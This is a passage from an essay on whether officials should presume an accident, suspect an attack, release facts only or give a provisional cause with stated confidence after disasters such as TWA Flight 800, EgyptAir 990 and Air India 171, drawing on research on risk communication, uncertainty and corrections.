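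Presuming an accident would have helped neither man, because nobody could mistake ten bombs for an accident. Spain's ministers were not cautious enough about who had planted them.

### Costs that researchers have estimated

Fear of flying can kill people on the roads, because driving is more dangerous than flying the same distance. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) that about 1,500 Americans died in the year after September 11 because they drove instead of flying. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009), allowed for weather, road conditions and earlier trends, and attributed as many as 2,300 road deaths to the attacks. But Jenny Su and colleagues, in another 2009 study, found that the rise was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, and suspected stress and drinking more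 than extra driving.

These figures give only a rough upper limit on the effect a false report could have, because September 11 was a real attack, with four hijacked aircraft and nearly 3,000 dead. Some people who avoided airports afterward were responding to a danger that might have continued. No comparable estimate exists for Flight 800.

The FAA considered the effect of a false suspicion of terrorism when it justified its rule on fuel tanks. It estimated that the loss of a fully loaded large airliner would cost at least $1.2 billion, and said that after September 11 the public might at first mistake a fuel tank explosion for terrorism. It compared this to August 2006, when the discovery of a plot in Britain led British Airways to cancel 1,280 flights in eight days and easyJet and Ryanair to cancel 734 more. Unlike the suspicion the FAA described, the British plot was real, and the FAA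 did not estimate the cost of the disruption.

After Flight 800, President Clinton's commission on aviation safety and security, chaired by Vice President Al Gore, called for more spending on airport security. Its first report, in September 1996, asked for about $160 million, mainly for equipment. Congress provided $144 million for explosives detection and similar screening equipment in the 1997 budget. The commission's final report, in February 1997, called for about $100 million a year more. People who would presume an accident see this as money spent on the wrong problem, since no bomb had destroyed the aircraft.

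One could reply that the machines were worth having anyway. A suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and in the summer of 1996 Ramzi Yousef was on trial in New York for plotting to blow up American airliners. After September 11, Congress ordered explosives screening for every checked bag, so airports would have needed such equipment within a few years.

A baggage scanner might never have detected the Avianca bomb, which was under a passenger seat. A system that selected passengers for extra checks, which the commission had also recommended, picked out more than half of the September 11 hijackers, but the extra checks covered only their luggage. In a 2007 paper on post-9/11 airport security, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated that checking all bags also cut passenger numbers by about 6% and may have caused more than 100 road deaths as people drove instead.

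Even so, the reply mostly succeeds. Lockerbie and the Yousef plot were reason enough to buy scanners, whatever had destroyed Flight 800. Some of the spending may have been wasteful, but that is a weak argument against suspecting an attack unless the spending delayed the repair of the fuel tanks.

### Costs that remain conjecture

The hunt for a bomber probably wasn't what delayed the fuel tank repair. Air conditioning units under the centre tank of a Boeing 747 heat any fuel in it. On 26 August 1996, Boeing ran these units on the ground for about two hours, then flew a 747 with about as little fuel in that tank as TWA Flight 800 had carried. The fuel warmed by about 40°F, although TWA's handbook warned of only 10 to 20°F. The vapour was too thin to burn on the ground, but it became explosive as the aircraft climbed and the air pressure fell. A single spark would then have been enough to ignite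 it. Regulators had relied on keeping every spark out of the tank, and the NTSB eventually listed that approach as a contributing factor in the crash.

The NTSB sent its *Safety Recommendation* (1996) to the FAA on 13 December 1996, five months after the crash. It asked for designs that would stop airliners flying with explosive vapour in their tanks, for instance by filling the empty space with nitrogen. In the meantime, it wanted airlines to load cool fuel into the centre tank and manage the heat beneath it. The NTSB was able to recommend these changes without knowing what had ignited the vapour. It had found no bomb or missile damage on the parts recovered from in and around the tank, but it still listed a bomb or missile among the possible ignition sources. The FAA took up the recommendations in April 1997, while a missile, a bomb and a mechanical failure were all still under investigation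 (Federal Register, 1997).

The final rule came on 21 July 2008, more than eleven and a half years after the recommendation. The FBI's inquiry overlapped with only the first eleven months of that period. Lopez reported that by July 1997 the FAA and the NTSB were arguing over the remedy. The FAA issued a rule on removing sources of ignition in May 2001, but in 2005 the NTSB complained that tanks were as flammable as they had been in 1996 (Claims Journal, 2005). Airlines had objected to the cost, and the FAA later said that years of research had made nitrogen systems far cheaper than first thought. The FAA forecast that four more American airliners would probably explode over the next 35 years if nothing changed.

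The FBI probably had little to do with this delay. Grassley thought the bureau had risked public safety by holding back the ATF's report, but the NTSB had already identified the danger and asked the regulator to act. A public less worried about bombs might have pressed harder for the repair, but there is no way to measure that.

Retaliation could have done far more harm. On 25 June 1996, three weeks before the crash, a truck bomb at the Khobar Towers housing complex in Saudi Arabia killed 19 American airmen, and American officials suspected Iran. Tauss writes that if a state had sponsored the destruction of Flight 800, the United States would have considered it an act of war. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, recalled in his memoir *Against All Enemies* (2004) that officials had been discussing military action against Iran since Khobar. When he heard about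 the crash, he feared it would lead to war.

The Washington Institute (1996), a think tank, warned on 7 August that if Iran was behind Khobar or Flight 800, the evidence would probably be inconclusive and the United States might have to act anyway. It recommended isolating Iran, tightening sanctions and deterring further attacks. The Washington Times (2014) describes a memorandum that an aide to Clarke wrote around July 1996, which predicted that pressure on the president to act decisively would rise sharply if terrorists struck again. The memorandum was about attacks on American forces, and the think tank did not speak for the government. Together with Clarke's account, these documents show that a false report of an Iranian attack would have been dangerous in the summer of 1996, but not that Clinton was close to ordering a strike over Flight 800.

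The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on the evening of 15 February 1898, killing about 260 of her crew, while Spain was fighting a rebellion in Cuba. Her captain, Charles Sigsbee, telegraphed Washington that the public should withhold judgment until he could report further. Newspapers blamed Spain almost immediately, and Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, privately blamed Spanish treachery. In March a naval court of inquiry concluded that a mine had set off the ship's magazines, though it could not determine who had laid it. The United States declared war on Spain in April.

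Admiral Hyman Rickover had the evidence re-examined for *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (1976). His engineers found that the damage fitted an explosion inside the ship, most likely after a fire in a coal bunker heated the magazine next to it. A 1998 computer study for National Geographic was less certain and did not rule out a mine. If Rickover was right, the court's finding was a false attack report, even though it followed a formal inquiry of about a month.

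The war killed fewer than 400 Americans in battle and more than 2,000 by disease, as well as Spaniards, Cubans and Filipinos. Any estimate of how many of those deaths the report caused is conjecture. President McKinley's war message relied mainly on Spain's conduct in Cuba, and support for intervention was strong before the *Maine* arrived in Havana. The explosion made a peaceful settlement harder, but nobody can know whether one would have been reached without it.

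### What presuming an accident would have changed

Presuming an accident would probably have shortened the FBI's inquiry into Flight 800 and let Marx take his photographs. In Illinois, calling the contractor would have been the natural next step. But the presumption would have had little effect on the fuel tank rule, which the NTSB was already pressing for. In 1898, Sigsbee's advice to wait would have served as well as declaring the Maine's explosion an accident.

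The rule also depends on evidence of a crime turning up without anyone looking for it. Investigators found the Avianca bomb by examining the wreckage, as they would after any crash, but in The Dalles the ordinary methods of tracing an outbreak failed. Safety investigators are likely to find a crime that damaged the machine they are examining, but much less likely to find one that looks like ordinary bad luck.

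Thurmond's position at the 1999 hearing allowed for this. He thought the FBI had been right to search aggressively for evidence of a bomb or missile, given the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City bombings and the Yousef trial. But he was worried by reports that it had become preoccupied with a crime and had mishandled evidence, which might have delayed the right answer. To meet his complaint, the FBI would have had to set a point for reviewing the case, such as when most of the wreckage had reached the hangar, and share what it had with the NTSB in the meantime, but no one would have had to tell the public that the crash was an accident.

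## The case for releasing facts and naming no cause

Air accident investigators avoid presuming either an attack or an accident by telling the public what they have established and naming no cause until the inquiry is over. If officials have reported only that a recorder stopped at a certain second, they have nothing to retract whether the cause turns out to be a bomb or faulty wiring.

Releasing facts without naming a cause also suits the purpose of these inquiries. Stovold and colleagues quote the rule in Annex 13 that an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators who aren't looking for a culprit don't need to name one in the first week. They also rely on pilots, mechanics and manufacturers to talk to them, and people talk less freely once they have been publicly blamed.

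### What investigators release, and when

The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, revised in August 2024, explains the American version of this practice to the press offices of airlines, manufacturers and airports. After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team that usually stays at the scene for four to ten days. One of the agency's five board members goes with the team as the main spokesperson, and the investigator in charge and a media officer may also speak. They hold regular briefings, give only facts, and do not speculate.

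Outsiders do much of the investigative work, so the NTSB has to control what they say too. It brings in the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the unions as "parties" to the investigation, and the law makes the FAA a party to every air crash inquiry. The parties supply experts to help gather facts, but only the NTSB analyses the facts and decides the cause. Each party may have a lot to lose from that decision. At the first meeting the investigator in charge asks them not to discuss the investigation in public and warns that doing so is "a serious infraction of NTSB rules". The agency keeps reporters, lawyers and press officers out of the evening meetings where the teams compare progress.

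The NTSB argues that this rule protects everyone because it limits competition and "spin". Without it, a manufacturer could hint that the pilots were to blame and a pilots' union could hint that the engines were, and each might use a true fact to do so. The parties can still talk, and as a rule of thumb they may say after the accident whatever they could have said the day before. An airline can give the date of an aircraft's last major inspection, but it can't claim that the aircraft had no relevant maintenance problems, because that is a judgement about the cause. An airport can say how many fire engines it sent but not that the response was excellent.

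The guidance lists no penalty beyond the warning, but the NTSB has punished parties for talking publicly. In June 2024 a Boeing executive discussed with reporters how a panel came to blow out of an Alaska Airlines 737 that January. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to information from the investigation.

Some weeks after the team goes home, the NTSB lets the FAA release the air traffic control recordings. It then opens a public file with the factual reports and the relevant parts of the cockpit transcript, but never releases the cockpit audio. The board usually votes on the cause 12 to 18 months after the accident.

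In a set of slides, Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's vice chairman, argued that the agency should be the only source of facts because they have to be correct and the public has to get them in context. A correct fact can mislead without context, as the early loss of part of Flight 800's fuselage did.

Annex 13 gives other countries a timetable, which the airlines' trade association, IATA, summarizes in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). If an accident draws heightened public attention, the investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days, giving established facts and the progress of the inquiry. They must publish the final report as soon as they can, and within 12 months if possible. Before that, they send a draft to the other states entitled to take part, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. If the final report takes longer than 12 months, the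 investigators must issue a statement on each anniversary describing their progress and any safety issues they have found.

Investigators ask the public to wait for a final report, but states often don't publish one. Mark Searle, IATA's safety director, told Reuters that states publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under these rules (Lampert, 2026, *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*). Stovold and colleagues cite a similar figure, 57%, for 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023. Investigators have a stronger case for asking people to be patient in countries that publish their reports.

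### When the police take over

Hart's slides list criminal activity as the exception to the NTSB's leadership. In that case, the FBI takes over and facts are "no longer freely disclosed". Detectives have good reasons for this, since a suspect who knows what they have found can adjust his story, and prosecutors don't want future jurors to have seen the evidence on television. But people notice when the briefings stop, which happens just when the public most wants to know whether the disaster was an attack.

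The crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 showed that even a plan to hand over the inquiry can suggest a cause. The Boeing 767 was flying from New York to Cairo on 31 October 1999 when it dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. It crashed in international waters, and Egypt, where the aircraft was registered, asked the NTSB to run the inquiry. Two weeks later the Navy recovered the cockpit voice recorder. The relief first officer, Gameel el-Batouty, had been alone at the controls when the dive began, and he had repeated an Arabic phrase that means roughly "I rely on God".

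On 15 November the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, said that officials were deciding whether the inquiry should remain under his agency, and news organisations reported that the FBI was about to take it over. Hall had named no cause. But the FBI would take over only if officials suspected a crime, and the reports about the recording made el-Batouty the obvious suspect. American news outlets, citing unnamed officials, reported that he had said "I made my decision now", but those words turned out not to be on the tape.

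Many Egyptians were outraged that Americans had taken an everyday expression of faith as a sign of suicide. Egypt's government asked for its own experts to hear the recording, and the NTSB put off handing the investigation to the FBI, which never took the lead. In March 2002 the board found that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's investigators blamed a mechanical fault in the elevator controls, which raise and lower the nose.

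The NTSB therefore agreed with the public verdict of November 1999 about who had caused the dive, but not about why. The verdict was still premature. The facts-only rule had not prevented it, because people inferred a cause from the choice of agency even though the chairman would not name one.

Elsewhere, a criminal inquiry can stop the safety investigators from publishing at all. Stovold and colleagues say that parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common source of delay, and that some states suspend the safety investigation until the case is over. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told Reuters that states usually blame a shortage of expert staff, but that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. China has still not published a final report on the China Eastern airliner that crashed in 2022 with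 132 people on board. That year the Wall Street Journal reported a preliminary American assessment that someone in the cockpit had crashed it intentionally.

### Facts that point to someone

On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed into a medical college hostel seconds after takeoff from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published its preliminary report on 12 July, meeting the 30-day target.

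The AAIB's *Preliminary Report* gives the sequence from the flight recorder. About three seconds after lift-off, the fuel switches for the two engines went from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. Both engines began to lose power. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other answered that he hadn't. About ten seconds after the first change, the first engine's switch went back to "run", and the second engine's switch followed four seconds later. The engines began to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover. The recording ended 32 seconds after lift-off.

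The AAIB named no cause and did not say which pilot had asked the question. In the foreword it warned that using the report for anything except preventing accidents could lead to "erroneous interpretations". It also included facts that might point to a fault. In 2018 the FAA had warned airlines that the locking feature on some Boeing 737 fuel switches was disengaged, and the 787's switches have a similar design. Air India had not made the suggested inspections, because they were voluntary. But nobody had reported a defect in this aircraft's switches since 2023, and the AAIB recommended no action to other 787 operators. Readers could easily take that to mean the agency did not suspect the aircraft.

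Most of them focused on the pilots. Fortune (2025) noted that the AAIB had drawn no conclusions, but its opening sentence said the switches "were moved". The AAIB had written that they "transitioned", which leaves open whether someone moved them. SKYbrary, a specialist reference site for aviation safety, went further. Its entry *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025* says the recording "confirms that action by one of the pilots" interrupted the fuel. The AAIB had reported a question and a denial, which do not confirm this. Within a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials' early assessment of the evidence was that the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, had turned off the switches. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called such reports premature and speculative.

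On 31 July an opposition member of parliament asked what the government was doing about the "premature attribution of pilot error" in the report. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Report of AAIB* (2025) replied that the report rested on the available facts and contained no conclusion. Both had a point, because the AAIB had not attributed the crash to anyone, but readers could still suspect the two pilots, who were the only people in the cockpit and had both died.

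Sabharwal's father has asked the Supreme Court for an independent investigation. He says AAIB officials who visited his home implied that his son had cut the fuel, according to the Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026). The Federation of Indian Pilots accuses the bureau of unlawfully disclosing protected information. Petitioners want it to disclose more, arguing that nobody can trust the inquiry without independent access to the cockpit recording. The AAIB replies that Indian law forbids it to release the recording. Its paraphrase of a single exchange from the two-hour recording satisfied neither side.

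For nearly a year the AAIB published little else. The Hindustan Times' *Year after AI-171 crash, new AAIB status report offers no details* reports that the pilots' federation urged the ministry not to issue the anniversary statement, fearing that an update without a cause would only add to the confusion. The AAIB issued it anyway on 12 June 2026, claiming significant progress but giving no new facts.

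Less than seven weeks later, the government told parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches, and that the manufacturer's plant in Seattle was examining the complete thrust control module, according to IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026). This finding was important because it weakened one of the main explanations that would clear the pilots. It came from a junior minister, but would have been more useful in the anniversary statement, next to a list of the faults that the team had yet to exclude. The AAIB has also told the Supreme Court that it conducted a "psychological autopsy", which usually means reconstructing a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. Few people will think this is routine, although it may be when a crash might involve a pilot's actions.

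Critics have offered other facts. The Foundation for Aviation Safety, an American advocacy group, says it sent the AAIB documents showing chronic electrical and computer faults in the aircraft. The bureau replied that it had examined them, according to Republic World's *US Based Aviation Safety Foundation Alleges 'Lack of Transparency'* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the pilots' federation wrote to the AAIB asking it to look into an electrical fire on the same aircraft in January 2022, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*. The federation said it was not suggesting that the fire had necessarily contributed to the crash.

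The investigators had expected a draft final report around October. On 18 November the solicitor general told the Supreme Court that they were at the "fag end" of the investigation, and the court adjourned for two to three weeks, according to Mohanty's *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that the government has set no date for publication.

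Leaving the switches out of the preliminary report would have been worse, because airlines were flying 787s every day, and their pilots and passengers had a strong interest in knowing that both engines had lost their fuel supply. But the AAIB could have done better without breaking its rule. It listed what it was examining but never said plainly that it did not yet know whether a person or a fault had operated the switches. That was also a fact, and headline writers would have found it hard to leave out.

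### When the investigating state is a suspect

Releasing only facts works if the investigators want the facts to come out. Annex 13 lets the state that runs the inquiry decide what to release, as Egypt did after the Metrojet bombing.

Another participating state has one remedy if the investigating state fails to publish a final report or an anniversary statement promptly. It can ask for consent to release a statement on safety issues, and if it gets no reply within 30 days, it should release the statement after coordinating with the other participants. The first anniversary statement falls due a year after the accident, so this remedy would normally take about 13 months, whereas Iran dropped its denials about Flight 752 after three days.

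ICAO had cases like these in mind when it adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 in March 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026), refers to recent accidents linked to suspected "unlawful interference", ICAO's term for hijacking, sabotage and similar acts. Some states had ended their investigations early or transferred them entirely to other organisations, so the safety report came late or never.

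Besides delegating an inquiry, a state with an actual or perceived conflict of interest may now invite ICAO or other countries to observe it, and may give the public timely, verified facts. Observers could make a difference, since a foreign official at the crash site outside Tehran on the first morning would have seen the bulldozers. But these steps are optional, and a state with something to hide decides whether it has a conflict of interest, whom to invite and what to verify.

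Stovold and colleagues describe firmer provisions under which the state where the accident happened must complete its investigation and publish the result, not just open one, even if it delegates the work. A criminal case no longer justifies suspending the safety investigation or withholding the final report. This would help with the delays that police inquiries cause, but it concerns the final report, so detectives can still withhold the facts in the first weeks.

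The amendment applies from 23 November 2028, so current cases fall under the old rules. On 30 September 2026 there was a stabbing in the cockpit of a flydubai jet bound for Israel, and Saudi Arabia opened an Annex 13 investigation. Six weeks later, Lampert reported that it was unclear whether there would be a preliminary report and that the Saudi government had not answered her agency's questions.

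Investigators can have a conflict of interest even when no missile or bomb is involved. According to a petition to India's Supreme Court, three of the five members of the team investigating the Air India crash are serving officials of the country's aviation regulator, and the inquiry may need to examine how that regulator supervised the airline. The Hindustan Times' *Why AAIB’s AI-171 investigation faces a major crisis of confidence*, a highly critical article, cites an ICAO manual that warns against borrowing staff in this way, because they may fear retribution when they return to their old jobs. Nobody has shown that this has skewed the inquiry, but it does make outsiders less willing to accept the AAIB's choice of which facts to release.

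### Whether facts keep rumour out

Investigators say that rumours spread when there is no news, and that releasing reliable facts frequently helps limit them. This is their answer to critics of the facts-only rule, who say that if officials won't discuss the cause, someone less careful will.

The Air India crash is a poor test of releasing facts often and naming no cause, because investigators rarely released any. The AAIB published its preliminary report in the middle of the night without a press conference, and by the summer of 2026 its director general had yet to hold a briefing on the crash, according to the Hindustan Times. French investigators did much better after an Air France jet disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009. They published a 104-page interim report that December, before they had found the flight recorders.

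The American cases are a better test, with mixed results. The false quotation from EgyptAir 990 came from officials speaking anonymously, and more briefings would not have stopped them. The rule binds only the parties to an investigation. In January 2025, the day after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people, President Trump suggested that diversity policies at the FAA were to blame, and the NTSB could only continue its briefings.

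Regular releases of facts probably help with rumours about what happened. If investigators announce that they have found the recorder or tested the fuel, people can stop guessing about it. Such releases help less when people want to know whether someone did it on purpose, because a list of facts doesn't tell a layman how much each one matters. Few readers of the Air India report could judge how often a fuel switch fails, or whether two could fail a second apart. The investigators could, but their rule stopped them from giving an opinion, while the newspapers, unions and lawyers had no such rule.

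## The case for stating a provisional cause and how sure it is

Supporters of the fourth view reject the investigators' rule against offering an opinion. They want officials to name the cause they think most likely, say how sure they are, and explain what evidence would change their minds. People decide whether to fly and whom to blame based on their best guess, and officials can usually make a better one. A guess given with honest odds isn't a premature attribution, even if it turns out to be wrong. Under this approach, the Air India investigators could have told readers how likely they thought it was that two fuel switches would fail a second apart.

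Two governments have done something close to this after air disasters. Four days after the Metrojet crash, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said there was a "significant possibility" that an explosive device had brought the aircraft down, and Britain halted flights to Sharm el-Sheikh. The day after Flight 752 was shot down, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile and that this "may well have been unintentional". He was firmer about the missile than about the motive, and the Canadian team later reached much the same conclusion. But both men had secret intelligence, which most officials don't have in the first days.

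### Advice from public health

In November 2001, the CDC asked Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, to help it with the anthrax letters. His notes became *Anthrax, Bioterrorism, and Risk Communication* (Sandman, 2001), which contains 26 recommendations.

In their column *It Is Never Too Soon to Speculate*, Sandman and Lanard (2003) argue that the public and the media will speculate whatever officials do, and that officials should show them how to do it well. On 13 September 2003, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center said it was too early "to even speculate" about where Hurricane Isabel might hit the east coast. Two days earlier, the meteorologist William Gray had put the chance of it hitting the United States at more than 50%. Gray's estimate was just as uncertain, but people could use it to plan. Isabel came ashore in North Carolina on 18 September.

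Their other example is closer to the question of attack or accident. When a virology student in Singapore caught SARS, people guessed that he had been infected at work, because other researchers in his laboratory handled the live virus. A health ministry spokeswoman asked the public not to speculate. The head of the agency that oversaw the laboratory said there was "absolutely no way" the student could have been given the wrong virus. Sandman and Lanard pointed out that this was speculation too, and more reckless than the public's. About a week later, a review panel concluded that he had caught the virus in the laboratory, from a contaminated sample.

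Sandman and Lanard argue that people notice speculation when it is alarming and miss it when it is reassuring. Tommy Thompson was offering reassuring speculation when he called the first anthrax case of 2001 isolated. In *Guidelines for Responsible Speculation* (2004), they tell officials to keep repeating that they aren't sure and to avoid sounding too optimistic. They admit that excessive pessimism is also a mistake but think it is much rarer. Sandman (2013) adds that it is wrong to reassure people in a real emergency, because their worry moves them to protect themselves.

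Public health agencies agree with part of this. The World Health Organization advises authorities to be candid about risks and about what they do and don't know, according to *Key topics in pandemic health risk communication*. The CDC's emergency manual tells spokespeople to be first, right and credible, and being right includes explaining what officials don't yet know and how they are trying to find out. An air accident investigator could follow both sets of advice without naming a cause. Sandman and Lanard also want officials to weigh the possibilities in public.

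### How intelligence analysts grade a judgement

Vague words are a poor way to state how sure a provisional cause is. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior people responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he learned that State Department readers had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely, he asked the colleagues who had agreed to it what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Hammond's "significant possibility" has the same problem. Saying that nothing can be ruled out, as Spanish officials did after the 2025 blackout, gives people even less idea of the odds.

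American analysts now rate both how likely a judgement is to be true and how good the evidence for it is. A 2015 directive assigns percentages to words about likelihood, so that "likely" means 55 to 80% and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%. Analysts describe the quality of the evidence by stating low, moderate or high confidence. If the only evidence about an explosion is one intercepted phone call in which someone boasts of planting a bomb, an analyst might think a bomb likely but have low confidence in that judgement. The directive bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

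Governments sometimes use these scales in public when they attribute cyberattacks. In October 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that Russian military intelligence was "almost certainly" responsible for several attacks, including the theft of athletes' medical files from the World Anti-Doping Agency. That sentence uses both scales, which the American rule forbids. In January 2017, American agencies published their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. Readers could see that the agencies agreed on the conclusion but differed on the strength of the evidence.

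A stated confidence level is useful only if it is accurate. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, which it had in fact abandoned in the 1990s. But analysts can be accurate. In a 2014 paper, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that most events the analysts called likely did happen. When the analysts' odds were off, they were usually too cautious. But these analysts had time to write their forecasts and were mostly predicting political events, which is different from judging the cause of a crash before anyone has raised the wreckage.

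### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often fear that people will mistake an admission of uncertainty for incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some saw only the number, while others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

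The researchers report effect sizes, written *d*, which give the difference between two groups as a share of the usual spread in people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four online experiments, admitting uncertainty lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.12. Almost all of that came from the vague sentence, which lowered trust by 0.21, while the range lowered it by 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero. Trust in the number itself fell by 0.34, which is reasonable, since people should rely less on a number once they learn that it is uncertain.

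In the second experiment, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, or replaced "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot". If the same holds for statements about causes, many people won't notice the difference between moderate and high confidence.

On 15 October 2019, the team showed BBC readers one of three versions of a real news article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw the figure given as a range noticed that it was less certain but trusted the statisticians no less.

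Later studies mostly agree. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered trust by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Neither wording had an effect in a second study of 2,309 people in Britain. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust. In 23 of the experiments, trust did not change significantly.

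So candour does little harm to trust at first, but Kerr and colleagues never found that it raised trust either. The benefit comes later, if the first statement proves wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective, and the rest heard that it was between 50 and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the speaker equally. They then read that the true figure was nearer 40%, and the group given the single figure now trusted the speaker less than the other group did, by 0.34.

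The uncertain announcement was also wrong, since 40% is outside its range. People seem to have forgiven the mistake because the speaker had warned them that the estimate might be wrong. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, got a similar result with 800 people and a fictitious statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Some participants read a version that expressed no doubt. Others read that the statement was uncertain, and some of them were also given a reason, such as the small number of people vaccinated so far. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), those who had read about the uncertainty lost less trust when new evidence contradicted the statement, and giving a reason did no harm.

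*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews evidence that stating uncertainty can reduce trust. In an experiment in Spain about an invented flu outbreak, uncertain statements lowered trust in the health ministry, even with a reminder that nobody has perfect knowledge of a health risk. Disagreement between experts lowers trust more than a single expert's doubt does. This is a problem when more than one agency investigates a disaster. If the FBI and the NTSB had each published odds on what caused the Flight 800 crash, the public would probably have thought the agencies were quarreling.

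Telling people about uncertainty may also make them less willing to protect themselves. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes recent trials in Norway and the United States in which people who learned how uncertain the evidence was were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect against COVID-19. That is a sensible response to weak evidence about glasses. But officials who want travellers to avoid an airport because of a possible bomb should expect fewer to stay away if they are honest about how uncertain the threat is.

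None of this evidence directly shows how people would react to "probably a bomb, but we have low confidence". Most of the participants were judging a statistic. Nobody they knew had died, and they answered within minutes without hearing a rival expert. A range also has no obvious equivalent when the question is which of two things happened, though a percentage comes close. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether trust survives when officials express uncertainty repeatedly, as the fourth view would require.

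### Whether officials can take back a first account

People can trust an official who admits a mistake and still be influenced by what the official first said. In 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a fictitious warehouse fire, supposedly caused by flammable materials in a closet. The participants later read that the closet had been empty. They remembered the correction but went on using the flammable materials to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that a correction can leave an event without a cause, and people prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one.

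Ecker, Lewandowsky and Apai, in *Terrorists brought down the plane!*, ran three experiments on almost exactly the mistake people feared with Flight 800. Participants first read that terrorists or bad weather had caused an invented plane crash, then that the real cause was a faulty fuel tank. Some kept relying on the first explanation. The terrorist story upset people more, but it was no harder to correct than the weather story. The Association for Psychological Science's *Piecing Together the Flight 370 Narrative* concludes from this work that a correction is more effective if it names the true cause than if it only withdraws the false one.

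Officials often can't wait until the cause is known. The NTSB didn't adopt a finding on the cause of the TWA Flight 800 crash until nearly three years after the FBI suspended its inquiry.

More reassuringly, a 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky of 32 studies with 6,527 participants found that corrections remove most, but not all, of the effect of false information. The remaining effect was small, a correlation of 0.05, where zero would mean no effect. Corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, had been heard several times, or had gone uncorrected for some time. All three conditions apply when an official wrongly blames a bomb on the first day and every channel repeats the claim until the laboratory reports months later. Corrections worked better when they came from the original source, so the official who made the mistake should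 be the one to correct it.

Most of these experiments began with a flat assertion, so they don't show whether "probably a bomb" is easier to take back than "a bomb". The best evidence on tentative reports comes from real news. In *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*, Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues questioned Americans, Australians and Germans about reports from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when journalists repeatedly described possible finds of weapons of mass destruction that all proved false. The researchers concluded that repeating tentative stories can create false memories in a substantial share of people, even if later reports disprove the stories. Americans also kept believing some reports that the media had retracted, while Australians and Germans, who were more suspicious of the motives for the war, discounted them.

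Saying nothing about the cause can also mislead. Patrick Rich of Kent State University found that a false cause is harder to correct when a report only implies it than when the report states it outright, according to Pacific Standard's *How Speculating Newscasters Keep Us Less Informed*. In the EgyptAir 990 case, nobody in authority had said on the record that the pilot had killed himself and his passengers, so there was no statement to withdraw. If officials had said, "We think suicide is possible, and here is what we haven't checked," they would at least have had something to correct.

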